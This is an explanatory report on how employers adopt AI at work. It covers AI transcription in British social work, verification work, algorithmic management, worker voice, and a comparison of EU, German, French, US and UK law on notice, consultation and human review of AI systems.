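# Responsible AI adoption at work: redesigning workflows and governing the change

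## What responsible AI adoption asks of an employer

Responsible AI adoption at work means introducing AI with care for the people who do the work as well as for the output. It includes choosing a tool, but mostly involves deciding who does each task, who checks the results, who is responsible for mistakes, and how to use the time saved. Employers, unions, regulators and researchers disagree about how much of this an employer should decide alone.

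British social workers spend only about a fifth of the week face to face with the people they support, and records take up much of the rest. Many councils have therefore bought AI transcription tools, which record a conversation and draft the case note or assessment from it. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Imogen Parker (2026) counts 85 local authorities that used the same tool in 2025. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI and data research body where Parker works, interviewed 39 social workers and managers across 17 authorities, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care.

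Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that in a 2024 trial in Swindon, the time spent on follow-up notes fell from four hours to one and a half, and the assessment conversation fell from 90 minutes to 35. The shorter conversation is the odder result, because the tool's main attraction is more time with people. Perhaps nobody had to stop to write things down, or perhaps something else was left out, but we can't tell which from the timings.

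Checking became a larger part of the job because social workers now edit notes that software has drafted. Some of Parker's interviewees spent a few minutes on this and others spent hours. They had caught garbled names and false reports of suicidal thoughts. A slight but consistent gender bias in the summaries would be harder to spot. The human effort of checking, correcting and recovering from AI output is called verification work. Two hours of it would use up most of the two and a half hours that Swindon saved on notes. Parker concedes that the tools, used responsibly, may produce notes at least as good as those of an overstretched social worker.

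Social workers are fully accountable for their use of AI tools despite a lack of training and guidance, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools*. Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the Institute's warning that errors could bring social workers professional or legal trouble.

Most interviewees said that they kept the time they saved and decided how to use it, but one team leader thought targets for bigger caseloads or quicker appointments could change this. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* describes a pilot with 20 staff in which practitioners reported saving about 11 hours a week, more than a quarter of a full-time job. In *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, Eichler (2026) reports that evaluations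 of these tools put efficiency ahead of outcomes for people. Somebody in the council will decide whether the 11 hours go to families, to checking or to extra cases, even if the project plan never mentions it.

### Workflow, agency, voice and augmentation

The councils changed a workflow, which is the sequence of tasks, hand-offs and decisions that produces a piece of work, including checking and repair. The current workflow is how people actually do the work before a change, which may differ from the manual. It often includes shadow use, meaning the use of AI tools that the employer has not approved or does not know about. The target workflow is the planned division of tasks, decision rights and checks between people and AI.

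Worker agency, as used from here on, has four parts: a say before decisions are made, discretion in daily work, the power to challenge a system or its output, and the chance to keep and build skill. One part can grow while another shrinks. The social workers had plenty of discretion, since they chose when to record and whether to use the summaries. They had less power to challenge the system, because they could correct a note but had little means of judging the model that drafted it. It is unclear whether a newly qualified social worker who rarely writes an assessment from scratch will learn to judge one. This is the usual worry about deskilling, the loss of a human ability because a machine has taken over the task that exercised it.

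Worker voice means the channels through which workers influence decisions, from surveys to collective bargaining.

Augmentation redesigns work so that people and AI together do it better, and people keep control and keep learning. Automation replaces the human part. A vendor's label is a poor guide to which one an employer will get, because a tool can shift from one to the other after purchase. Wolfe, Choe and Kidd (2025), in *The Architecture of AI Transformation*, describe this shift in customer-service chatbots. The software first drafts replies for a human agent, later handles whole categories of questions alone, and may eventually remove a tier of staff. Response times and cost per contact justify each step, so this can happen without anyone deciding to replace the agents. The paper, written partly from inside the technology consultancy Avanade, is theoretical, so its chatbot example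 shows how the shift can happen, not how often it does.

### Tools that workers use and tools that manage workers

An employer may introduce two different things under the name of AI. One is a tool that a worker uses for a task, like the transcription software. The other is algorithmic management, which is software that does some or all of a manager's work of assigning, monitoring or evaluating workers. The definition in EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) includes systems that only recommend and leave the final decision to a person. Workers seem to experience AI tools and algorithmic management differently. In the European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025), workers describe largely positive experiences with digital tools, while the Commission links monitoring and management technology to stress.

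An employer can easily turn an AI assistant into a monitoring system without noticing or intending to. The assistant typically logs who opened it and how often, and the IT department needs some of that data to manage the bill. A manager then asks why a third of the team never logs in, and someone builds a dashboard. Use becomes a target, and once the target enters the annual appraisal, the employer is using the logs to score its staff.

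The consultancy Deloitte reports that many organisations now make AI adoption a factor in promotions, performance reviews and pay, but it names none of them, so the extent of the practice is unclear. Deloitte thinks the approach works badly, since people can do the minimum that registers them as active users without otherwise changing how they work. It recommends tracking richer signals, such as whether workers question the AI's recommendations or how much of the AI's text they change. It adds that employers should not use such data for surveillance. That rule is sensible but offers weak protection, because the data reveals far more about a person's thinking than a log-in count does, and a later manager may ignore the rule. In a social work team, for example, a manager could use the same data and mistake an hour of careful checking for slow work.

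### Where the ideas come from

In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, of the Tavistock Institute in London, described how mechanisation had changed work in British coal mines. Under the older methods, small groups of miners did the whole job on a short stretch of coal and set their own pace. The mechanised longwall method split the job into narrow tasks over three shifts, and when one shift fell behind, the next could not do its part. Trist and Bamforth traced low output, absence and strain to this way of organising the work more than to the machinery. Later researchers in this sociotechnical tradition made joint optimisation their test of success, which means that the technical and social systems must work well together and a gain in one at the other's expense does not count. Wolfe and colleagues apply the same test to AI and argue that firms fit AI into old job designs, which speeds up single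 tasks but hardly changes the organisation.

Scandinavian unions drew a more political lesson in the 1970s. The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard to help local branches study the planning and control systems management was introducing and make their own demands. Later agreements gave workers the right to information about new systems and to elect their own representatives on technology. Unions and researchers in Sweden and Denmark ran similar projects. They judged a project by whether workers gained knowledge and bargaining strength and kept their skills, not by higher output alone.

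Corporate "responsible AI" programmes came much later and focused mainly on customers and the models themselves. Google and Microsoft both published AI principles in 2018, and other large firms set up reviews for bias, privacy and safety. A typical product is the model card, a short document on what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. Success in these programmes means that a model passes its tests and causes no harm to the people it serves. A transcription tool could pass such a review and still leave a social worker checking notes all evening.

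### How many employers use AI, and how few have redesigned the work

Estimates of how many employers use AI range from a fifth to nearly nine tenths, depending on who ran the survey and who answered it. The high figure is from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which reports that 88% of respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one business function in 2025, up from 78% a year earlier. A single use in one department is enough to count. The figures come from a survey by McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, and Stanford HAI warns that they are self-reported and indicate only the general direction of change.

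The low figure comes from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which recorded a rise in the share of businesses using AI from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu. TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) adds that this covers firms with at least ten employees and that the smaller ones lag, which probably explains part of the gap.

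The October 2026 Flash Eurobarometer, an EU opinion poll, asked small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies about AI and algorithmic management together. It found that 42% used them and another 21% planned to, though most users called their use limited and experimental. It also found that 49% of companies did not trust such systems with decisions about staff. EUbusiness reports that 36% of the companies interviewed monitor performance with these tools, while The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) gives 36% of the companies that use them. The second reading is almost certainly right, because both reports also put customer service at 47%, which can hardly be a share of all firms when only 42% use the tools. Performance monitoring would then be found in about 15% of the firms surveyed.

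Workers' own answers provide a third measure of AI use. European Central Bank economists found that the share of euro area workers using AI rose from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026) reports. Regular use is lower. Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) puts weekly use at 44% and daily use at about 18%.

Far fewer employers have changed the work itself. In an early 2026 survey, Deloitte found that 84% of organisations had not redesigned jobs or workflows around AI, and that fewer than 60% of workers with access to AI tools used them in their daily workflow. Deloitte sells help with this kind of redesign, so the 84% deserves some suspicion, though the general pattern is easier to believe than the exact figure. In the McKinsey data, scaled use of AI agents (systems that carry out several steps by themselves,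 using tools and acting on other systems) was in single-digit percentages in nearly every business function. Those answers date from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

### Who should have the last word

There are three main positions on who should govern AI adoption at work. The first is employer-led stewardship. Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by technology companies, argues for it in *When Companies Listen to Employees About AI, Everyone Benefits*, using two companies as examples. IBM interviewed employees about how they would want AI used in their jobs. EXL, a data and AI company with more than 65,000 staff, surveyed 5,500 of them about its internal rules for AI. Partnership on AI concludes that clear rules improve both compliance and innovation. Management also controls the budget and the systems, so it can act immediately, without waiting for legislation or collective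 bargaining. But the evidence comes from interviews with company leaders, not measured outcomes for workers, and employers can stop consulting employees whenever they choose.

The second position is that workers' representatives should share the decision. Workers can have three levels of voice: information, where the employer tells them about a decision; consultation, where the employer hears them before deciding; and codetermination, where the employer needs their agreement. In some countries a works council, a body elected by a firm's employees, has legal rights at all three levels. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) argues that hearing about a system shortly before installation gives workers no real influence, and that collective bargaining must cover its introduction and design. The paper cites an OECD experiment in three German firms,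 where consultation preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. That is a small sample, and the experiment tested consultation, which is weaker than the bargaining the paper recommends. Shared decisions also take time, and many workplaces have no union or works council.

That last difficulty is a large part of the case for legal minimum standards, which Aloisi and De Stefano also support. They want workers to know which systems are in use and to have a right to independent human review, and they want employers to assess the risks before and during use. These standards would come through the Quality Jobs Act, an EU proposal that the responsible commissioner hoped the Commission would adopt in early December 2026. The public seems receptive. Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), with fieldwork from spring 2024, found that 77% of Europeans favoured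 involving workers in the design and adoption of technology and 74% favoured a ban on fully automated decisions. Companies are warier of the law, and nearly half of those in the October 2026 poll named legal uncertainty as a barrier to AI. A new rule might ease that uncertainty if it is clear, but would make it worse if it is vague. Even with a clear rule, an employer could comply only on paper.

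An employer can be under all three positions at once, but the differences between them matter when people disagree. Suppose a council wants to raise caseloads by a tenth because notes now take less time, and the social workers object that checking the notes takes up the time saved. Under stewardship, managers listen and then decide, while under codetermination they need the consent of the workers' representatives. A legal floor might require managers to assess the extra workload first, but would still let them decide.

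### The order of the work

Parker found that tight resources pushed councils to move quickly, with light pilots and sometimes pared-down procurement. An employer with more patience would take the job in this order:

1. Find out which legal duties apply, since some of them fall before the system goes live.
2. Set up the group that will decide, and give it the authority to refuse.
3. Record the current workflow, including the workarounds and the shadow use.
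4. Give workers a say while the options are still open.
5. Design the target workflow.
6. Pilot it and count the full cost, verification work included.
7. Run it under human oversight, which means review by a person with the competence, time, information and authority to detect errors and override the system.
8. Settle what happens to jobs, pay and the time saved.

Decisions about jobs and pay come last because they depend on numbers from the pilot, but workers will ask about both on the first day. An employer with nothing to say by then should not expect workers to be candid about how they actually do their work.

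## What the law requires before and after work is changed

The legal check comes first because some duties apply before a system goes live, when the employer can still change or drop it. Others apply only once the system has contributed to a decision about someone. European law imposes more duties before launch, while American state law imposes more afterward, so a company that uses the same compliance plan for both will probably miss some of them.

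The law can require employers to notify workers, consult them or get their consent. These duties match the three levels of worker voice, which are information, consultation and codetermination. The law can also require a person to review the software's output before it affects a worker, or give workers a remedy when an employer ignores the other duties.

| Where | Notice | Consultation | Consent | Human review | Remedy |
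|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | What data the employer collects, and why | Workers' views on the risk assessment, "where appropriate" | No | For fully automated decisions with serious effects | Complaint, compensation, fines |
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Before a high-risk system goes live | Only if national law adds it | No | Oversight by a competent person | Explanation, fines |
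| EU platform work, once in national law | Yes | Yes, with an expert | No | Yes, with a reply within two weeks | Correction or compensation |
| Germany, with a works council | During planning | During planning | For technology able to monitor staff | As in EU law | Court order to stop |
| France, 50 or more employees | Before the decision | Yes, with an expert | No | As in EU law | Court suspends the tool |
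| US, with a union | Before the change | Bargaining to agreement or deadlock | No | Only by contract | Labour board order |
| California SB 947, from 1 July 2027 | After discipline or dismissal | No | No | If the employer relied mainly on software | Reinstatement, $500 penalty |
| Illinois | When AI is used in employment decisions | No | No | No | Discrimination claim |
| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | Yes | No | No | After an adverse decision | Attorney general only |
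| UK | What data the employer collects, and why | If enough staff ask for it | No | On request, after a fully automated decision | Complaint, compensation, fines |

### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. The high-risk list includes software that selects job applicants, influences promotion or dismissal, allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or monitors and evaluates performance. OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) explains that a system can be exempt if it has no significant effect on the human task, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The exemption never covers a system that profiles individuals, so software that ranks staff stays on the list. A transcription tool that drafts case notes would probably not count as employment software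 unless a manager used it to appraise staff.

Most of the Act's requirements fall on the provider, the company that makes the system. Before using a high-risk system, the employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. It must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use if the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. None of these duties requires the employer to ask for workers' views. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, summarises the employer's duties as informing workers and ensuring human oversight.

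Employers do not have to do any of this yet. The rules for employment systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them until 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Systems already on the EU market before the new date come under the high-risk rules only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An employer that bought a scoring tool in 2026 might therefore not have to notify anyone under the Act in 2028. How many tools this will exempt is unclear, because vendors update cloud software constantly and regulators have yet to decide which updates count as substantial modifications. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

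The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already covered every employer using AI. Article 4 used to require employers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The final wording, quoted in Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Lewis Silkin takes this to mean documenting training and awareness programmes without certifying anyone's competence. An annual slide presentation might be enough. The people who oversee high-risk systems will still need proper competence and training from December 2027.

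Since February 2025, the law has prohibited employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban affects products on sale today.

### Data protection law, which applies now

Until the AI Act's employment duties begin, most of the protection comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has covered workers' personal data since 2018, with or without AI. Article 22 prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as dismissal. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, workers can still give their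 side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for employers to avoid Article 22 by having a manager click "approve". In a case about a bank loan, the court held that the decision was made when the software produced the applicant's credit score, not when the bank's staff later acted on it. OnLabor interprets this to mean that human involvement makes no difference unless the person has a real influence on the outcome. An employer that approves a software ranking of candidates for promotion without properly reviewing it may therefore be breaking the law, although the court has not yet ruled on such a case.

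National courts and regulators have reached similar conclusions in cases about work. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled that Uber's human review of its decisions to cut off drivers was only a token one, OnLabor reports. In 2021 the Italian regulator fined the delivery companies Foodinho and Deliveroo about €2.5 million each because their systems scored riders and allocated work without enough transparency or opportunity to challenge the result. All three companies are platforms, where software makes an unusually large share of the decisions. An ordinary employer would have a better defence if it had a supervisor who knows the worker and uses that knowledge.

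The GDPR also requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Systematic monitoring of staff will nearly always qualify. The employer must:

- describe the processing and its purpose
- judge whether it is necessary and proportionate
- set out the risks to workers and the measures against them
- seek the views of workers or their representatives "where appropriate"
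- consult the regulator before starting, if a high risk remains.

The phrase "where appropriate" leaves room for an employer in a hurry to decide that it isn't. The assessment is still the closest EU-wide law comes to requiring employers to think before they buy a system. But as Aloisi and De Stefano point out, a system can comply with data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets, unfair schedules or excessive pressure.

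### Platform workers, and a promise to everyone else

People who work through apps have stronger rights on paper. The Platform Work Directive covers about 43 million people in the EU, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must explain such decisions, answer a request for review within two weeks, and correct a wrongful decision or pay compensation. It must also consult workers' representatives about its automated systems, and the representatives can call in an expert.

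Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted only three that had done so: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. About half of the other 24 were debating bills. Until the remaining countries act, couriers there will struggle to enforce the new rights against private platforms, because a directive binds governments first, and companies through national law.

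Warehouse and office workers have no equivalent. The Quality Jobs Act may provide one, but the European Commission had not adopted a proposal by the end of November 2026, so the planned chapter on algorithmic management has no published text. The Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) gives only its aims, which are to make automated decisions more transparent and human-centred and to protect employees from excessive monitoring. According to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, the Commission has not confirmed whether it will propose one directive or several instruments.

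Unions and employers want different things from the act. Pape reports that the European Trade Union Confederation asks for rules that keep a human in control, while the employers' federation BusinessEurope warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness. The European Parliament called for a directive on algorithmic management in December 2025. But Pape notes that the Commission could use the act to simplify existing burdens on companies, so it may add less than unions hope. Once there is a proposal, Parliament and governments have to negotiate it and countries then have to pass national laws, so an employer planning a system for 2027 can leave the act out of the timetable.

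### Germany, where the works council must agree

The Works Constitution Act gives German works councils rights at several points in a project. The earliest come from section 90, which requires the employer to inform the works council about planned working methods and processes, expressly including the use of AI since 2021. The employer must also consult the council early enough for its suggestions and objections to affect the plan. The council has no veto at this stage, but it learns about the plan before the contract is signed.

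Section 80 also lets the works council bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense. The council must normally show first that it needs one, but since 2021 the law has presumed the need whenever the council has to assess AI. The two sides must still agree on the expert and the cost, which can cause delays. Even so, the right is valuable, because without an expert the council would mostly have to rely on the vendor's description of the product.

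The works council's main power comes from section 87(1), number 6, which requires its consent to the introduction and use of technical devices "designed to monitor" the behaviour or performance of employees. The Federal Labour Court has long read "designed to" as "capable of", so the rule covers an AI assistant that logs who opened it and how often, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides, with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. Its decision replaces the agreement, so the works council cannot block a tool forever. The employer cannot start without an agreement or a committee decision, and if it tries, the works council can ask a court to stop it.

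A Hamburg case shows the limits of a works council's power. An employer let staff use ChatGPT in a browser through their own private accounts and published guidelines for doing so. The works council asked the labour court to stop this and lost in January 2024. The employer could not see into the private accounts, so it could not use them to monitor staff. The court treated the guidelines as instructions about how to do the work, which did not require the works council's consent. A company account would have given the employer better control over confidential data, but it would also have given the works council a say.

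All of this applies only where employees have elected a works council. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces has one, though large employers usually do.

### France, where the employer must wait for an opinion

In France, an employer with at least 50 employees must inform and consult the social and economic committee, the elected staff body, before it introduces new technology or decides to use any means of monitoring staff. The committee can appoint an expert, and the employer pays 80% of the fee in new-technology cases. The committee normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it uses an expert. Once the committee has given its opinion, the employer may go ahead even if that opinion is negative.

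An employer may not start using the tools before consultation has finished. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre suspended several AI applications that a company had put into a pilot phase while consultation was still under way. The company argued that it was only experimenting, but the court found that the employees concerned were already using the tools, at least in part, and that this was a first stage of implementation rather than a simple test. The suspension was to last until the consultation had finished. In July 2025, a court in Créteil also suspended AI tools for lack of consultation.

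These were urgent rulings by courts of first instance, so another judge could draw the line between testing and using a tool differently. An employer would probably still be safe having a few technicians try a tool on invented data. But a pilot in which staff use it for real work, as most employers intend, looks risky. French law makes it expensive to skip consultation, whether or not consultation improves the outcome.

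### The American patchwork

The United States has no general federal law on AI at work, so an employer's duties depend on whether its staff have a union and which state they work in.

A unionised employer must bargain before it changes pay, hours or other working conditions, and introducing software that monitors or scores staff usually counts as such a change. The employer must give the union notice and relevant information, and negotiate in good faith until the two sides agree or reach a genuine deadlock. After a deadlock, it may go ahead. If it makes the change sooner, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal labour regulator, can order it to restore the old arrangement. Some unions have signed contracts that give up the right to bargain over such changes. The larger limit on this protection is that only about 6% of private-sector employees belong to a union.

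California has gone furthest of the states. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a first bill, SB 7, in October 2025. The legislature passed its successor, SB 947 (the No Robo Bosses Act), on 31 August 2026, and Newsom signed it on 30 September. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions won on seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for. SB 947 applies from 1 July 2027, five months before the AI Act's employment duties do.

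From then on, a California employer may not discipline or dismiss anyone solely on the output of an automated decision system. No other US state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). If the employer relies primarily on the system, a human must corroborate the output. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (CDF Labor Law, 2026) explains the procedure. The reviewer must set aside any output that they find inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or that they cannot corroborate. If the decision stands, the employer must tell the employee that it relied primarily on the system and that a human checked the output. The notice must name a contact and explain the employee's right to a description of their own data.

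The bill became somewhat weaker as it moved through the legislature. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that earlier drafts covered "workers" and "deactivation", the platforms' word for cutting somebody off, while the final law covers "employees" and only discipline and termination. Workers could originally have asked for a copy of twelve months of their data, but employees now get only a description. The final law also drops the right to sue that earlier drafts gave workers, leaving enforcement to the labour commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. A large company could treat that sum as a running cost, though CDF Labor Law adds that the commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement, which would be a greater burden on the company than the fine.

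Much will depend on what counts as corroborating an output. The reviewer may use the data that produced it "or other relevant supporting information". CDF Labor Law expects reviewers to look at personnel files, work product and witness interviews. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) objects that a reviewer may end up checking the system's output against the system's own data. Its example is a warehouse worker whom Amazon fired in Baltimore. Amazon's lawyer had written that the productivity system generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors, and the company replied that supervisors could override it. The word "or" seems to support the objection, because it would let a reviewer rely on the original data alone. If a reviewer need only confirm that the logged idle time adds up to the reported total, the review won't help a worker who was idle because a conveyor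 broke.

California's privacy regulator defines human involvement better, requiring that the person know how to interpret the output, consider it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. From 1 January 2027, larger businesses that use automated technology to make significant employment decisions without such a person must notify workers beforehand, answer requests about how it reached a decision and, with some exceptions, let workers opt out. Anti-discrimination rules for automated employment systems have applied in the state since October 2025. Governor Newsom also signed AB 1883, which restricts AI surveillance that infers emotions, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). SB 951, another new law, requires the advance notice of some mass layoffs to include information about AI.

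Illinois has a simpler law, in force since 1 January 2026. It bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and similar decisions, and requires them to tell workers when they use AI for these decisions.

Colorado passed an AI act in 2024 but never applied it. Governor Jared Polis signed a much narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, after years of criticism from industry and less than two months before the original was due to take effect (Byte Back, 2026). The new law starts on 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence major employment decisions and requires clear notice, a process for adverse decisions that includes human review, and records kept for at least three years. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it (Argento, Gordon and Wang, *Colorado Amends its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing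 Obligations on Employers*).

State laws also differ on how much software must influence a decision before they apply. Under SB 947, the duty to corroborate begins when the employer relies "primarily" on the system. In Colorado a material influence is enough, and in Illinois the notice duty applies regardless of how much weight the AI carries. A high threshold gives employers a reason to claim that the manager made the decision. If a team leader looks at a score, then at an attendance sheet, and then issues a warning, it is unclear whether they relied primarily on the score. Until a case tests this, a cautious employer would corroborate whenever the file contains a score.

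### The objection about trivial software

Employers complain that notice rules cover software workers don't need to know about. Newsom agreed when he vetoed SB 7, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" (quoted in a legal alert on Mondaq). The complaint has some merit, because almost every business program now sorts, suggests or predicts something. If a company sends its staff forty notices a year, they will not read the one about the system that can get them fired. German law already covers everyday software. In 2018 the Federal Labour Court treated even an ordinary spreadsheet of attendance data as monitoring technology that needed the works council's consent, and declined to make an exception for minor cases.

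One reply is that a careful definition solves most of the problem. A California Senate committee analysis of an earlier version of SB 947 defines an automated decision system as one that assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. The definition excludes spam filters, firewalls and antivirus software, and the California Assembly's analysis adds calculators and databases to the exceptions. Shift-scheduling software would still be covered, but workers have good reason to want to know about it. The AI Act achieves a similar result by listing uses instead of technologies.

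California took a cruder approach and dropped advance notice from SB 947 altogether. This spares employers pointless notices, but employees may first hear about the system in their dismissal letter, when it is too late to question its design. Requiring notice before launch for a short list of serious uses would have met the governor's complaint with less harm to workers. German employers and works councils often negotiate one framework agreement for all minor software, such as spreadsheets, which suggests that even a very wide rule is workable where workers have someone to negotiate for them.

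### The United Kingdom

Britain has no statute on AI at work, so a council that buys a transcription tool for its social workers mainly has to consider data protection and equality law. UK data protection law, which derives from the GDPR, still requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing. But the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the ban on fully automated decisions. Employers can now make most decisions this way if they tell the person affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

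Consultation rights are limited. In organisations with at least 50 employees, staff can request standing arrangements for information and consultation, but generally at least 2% of them must ask, and few workforces have done so. The duty to consult on redundancies begins when an employer proposes 20 dismissals within 90 days, usually after it has already decided how to change the workflow.

### One call-scoring tool in three countries

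Suppose a company has customer-service centres in Cologne, Lyon and Ohio, each with 200 staff. The German site has a works council, the French site has a committee and the American site has no union. In spring 2027 the company wants software that transcribes every call, scores the agent on accuracy, speed and empathy, and ranks the agents for their team leader. Repeated low scores would lead to a warning. The empathy score is realistic, as Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the American health provider Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson about struggling with such a system because of a hoarse voice.

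In Cologne and Lyon, the company must first remove any empathy score that the software derives from the sound of the voice, because the AI Act already bans it. A score based on the transcript alone is probably outside the ban, because text is not biometric data, though it may be no fairer. Both sites need an impact assessment. Neither has to give the notice required by the AI Act until December 2027. The requirement may not apply even then if the vendor was already selling the tool before that date and does not substantially modify it afterwards.

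The Cologne managers must then tell the works council about the software while they are still planning, and pay for an expert if it wants one. They cannot run the software on live calls, even as a trial, until the works council agrees or a conciliation committee decides. The works council might accept the transcripts but refuse the ranking, or insist that team leaders see only averages. If the company later wants to dismiss an agent over low scores, it must consult the works council first, or the dismissal is void.

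In Lyon, the committee has one month to give its opinion, or two if it uses an expert. Even if the committee opposes the tool, management can start using it the next day, after telling each agent about the monitoring. If team leaders had quietly tried the tool on real calls before the committee gave its opinion, the committee could ask a court to suspend it. In either city, an agent facing dismissal can invoke Article 22 if the team leader only passed on the software's decision.

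The Ohio managers can start the scoring on Monday. They must follow the rules on recording calls and on discrimination, but no AI-specific law requires them to announce or explain the scoring. An agent with a hoarse voice who gets a warning could invoke federal disability law if the hoarseness counts as a disability. Otherwise, the agent's best protection may be to complain with colleagues, because federal labour law protects most employees who complain together about working conditions, even without a union. If the same centre were in California, AB 1883 would restrict the empathy score, and from July 2027 a human would have to corroborate any warning that relied mainly on the ranking.

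If the company wants a single launch date, it will have to wait until Cologne is ready. By then the company will have paid for an expert's report and negotiated limits on who sees the scores. No law requires it to extend those limits to Ohio, but doing so would cost little.

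## Setting up the group that decides

No single department could plan the call-scoring software well. A lawyer would know about the ban on voice-based empathy scores, but might not realize that the product includes such a score, since the vendor may market it as "customer warmth". An engineer could find the score in the documentation without knowing about the ban. The operations manager knows that calls run long in the week the bills go out, which makes every agent look slow. Security staff can find out where the recordings go and who at the vendor can listen to them. HR knows how managers use warnings in decisions about pay and dismissal. An occupational health adviser can judge whether constant scoring is likely to add to strain. The agents know which callers shout, and how to improve a speed score by ending difficult calls early.

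People in operations, finance, compliance and customer support know informal rules and exceptions that they rarely write down. Engineers who work without this knowledge tend to build AI agents that handle ideal cases but fail in real ones, according to *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026). The guide offers practitioners' opinions, based on their experience of building such systems, rather than measurements. Some of these practitioners work for consultancies and AI vendors.

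People in the group may not understand each other. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. In these studies, engineers often had no training in explaining test results to managers and compliance staff, and people from law, ethics or design struggled to turn a policy into something an engineer could build. Most of the studies rely on interviews, and they mainly concern companies that develop AI rather than employers that buy it. The problem is probably worse for buyers, because the engineers who understand the model work for somebody else.

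### Inventory, risk tiers and owners

The group's first task is to list the AI systems the employer already uses. NIST, the US standards institute, includes such an inventory among the outcomes it wants from organisations. A useful entry gives the system's task, vendor, data and owner, the people it affects, and whether it could score or rank staff, even if nobody uses it that way yet. AI agents need closer tracking because staff can create them easily. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, recommends giving each agent its own identity, tying it to a person or department, and managing all agents from one central system.

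The group then sorts the systems by risk. In one of the framework's case studies, the automation company Dayos let an agent handle its internal IT support. Dayos first scored every type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent suggests a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study is a good example of how to build tiers, but it gives no error rates, so it doesn't establish that these tiers are safe.

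Dayos's questions are about the damage a system can do by acting wrongly. Call-scoring software would look fairly harmless on that test, because it takes no action beyond reading calls and scoring them. IMDA also treats an AI agent that can only read data as less risky than one that can change it. Its risk factors include how much error the area of use can tolerate, but that would help only if whoever fills in the form thought of the call agents' jobs.

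An employer therefore needs a further question: can the output affect anyone's pay, workload, discipline or job? If it can, the system belongs in a high tier, however little it can do by itself. The tiers might look like this:

| Tier | Typical systems | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Register only | Spelling help, meeting summaries | The workflow's owner |
| Light review | Drafts that go to customers, agents that make reversible changes to records | The owner and one reviewer from another department |
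| Full review | Anything that scores, ranks, schedules or monitors staff, and any action that nobody can undo | The whole group, after any consultation the law requires |
| Refuse | Emotion scores taken from staff's voices or faces | Nobody |

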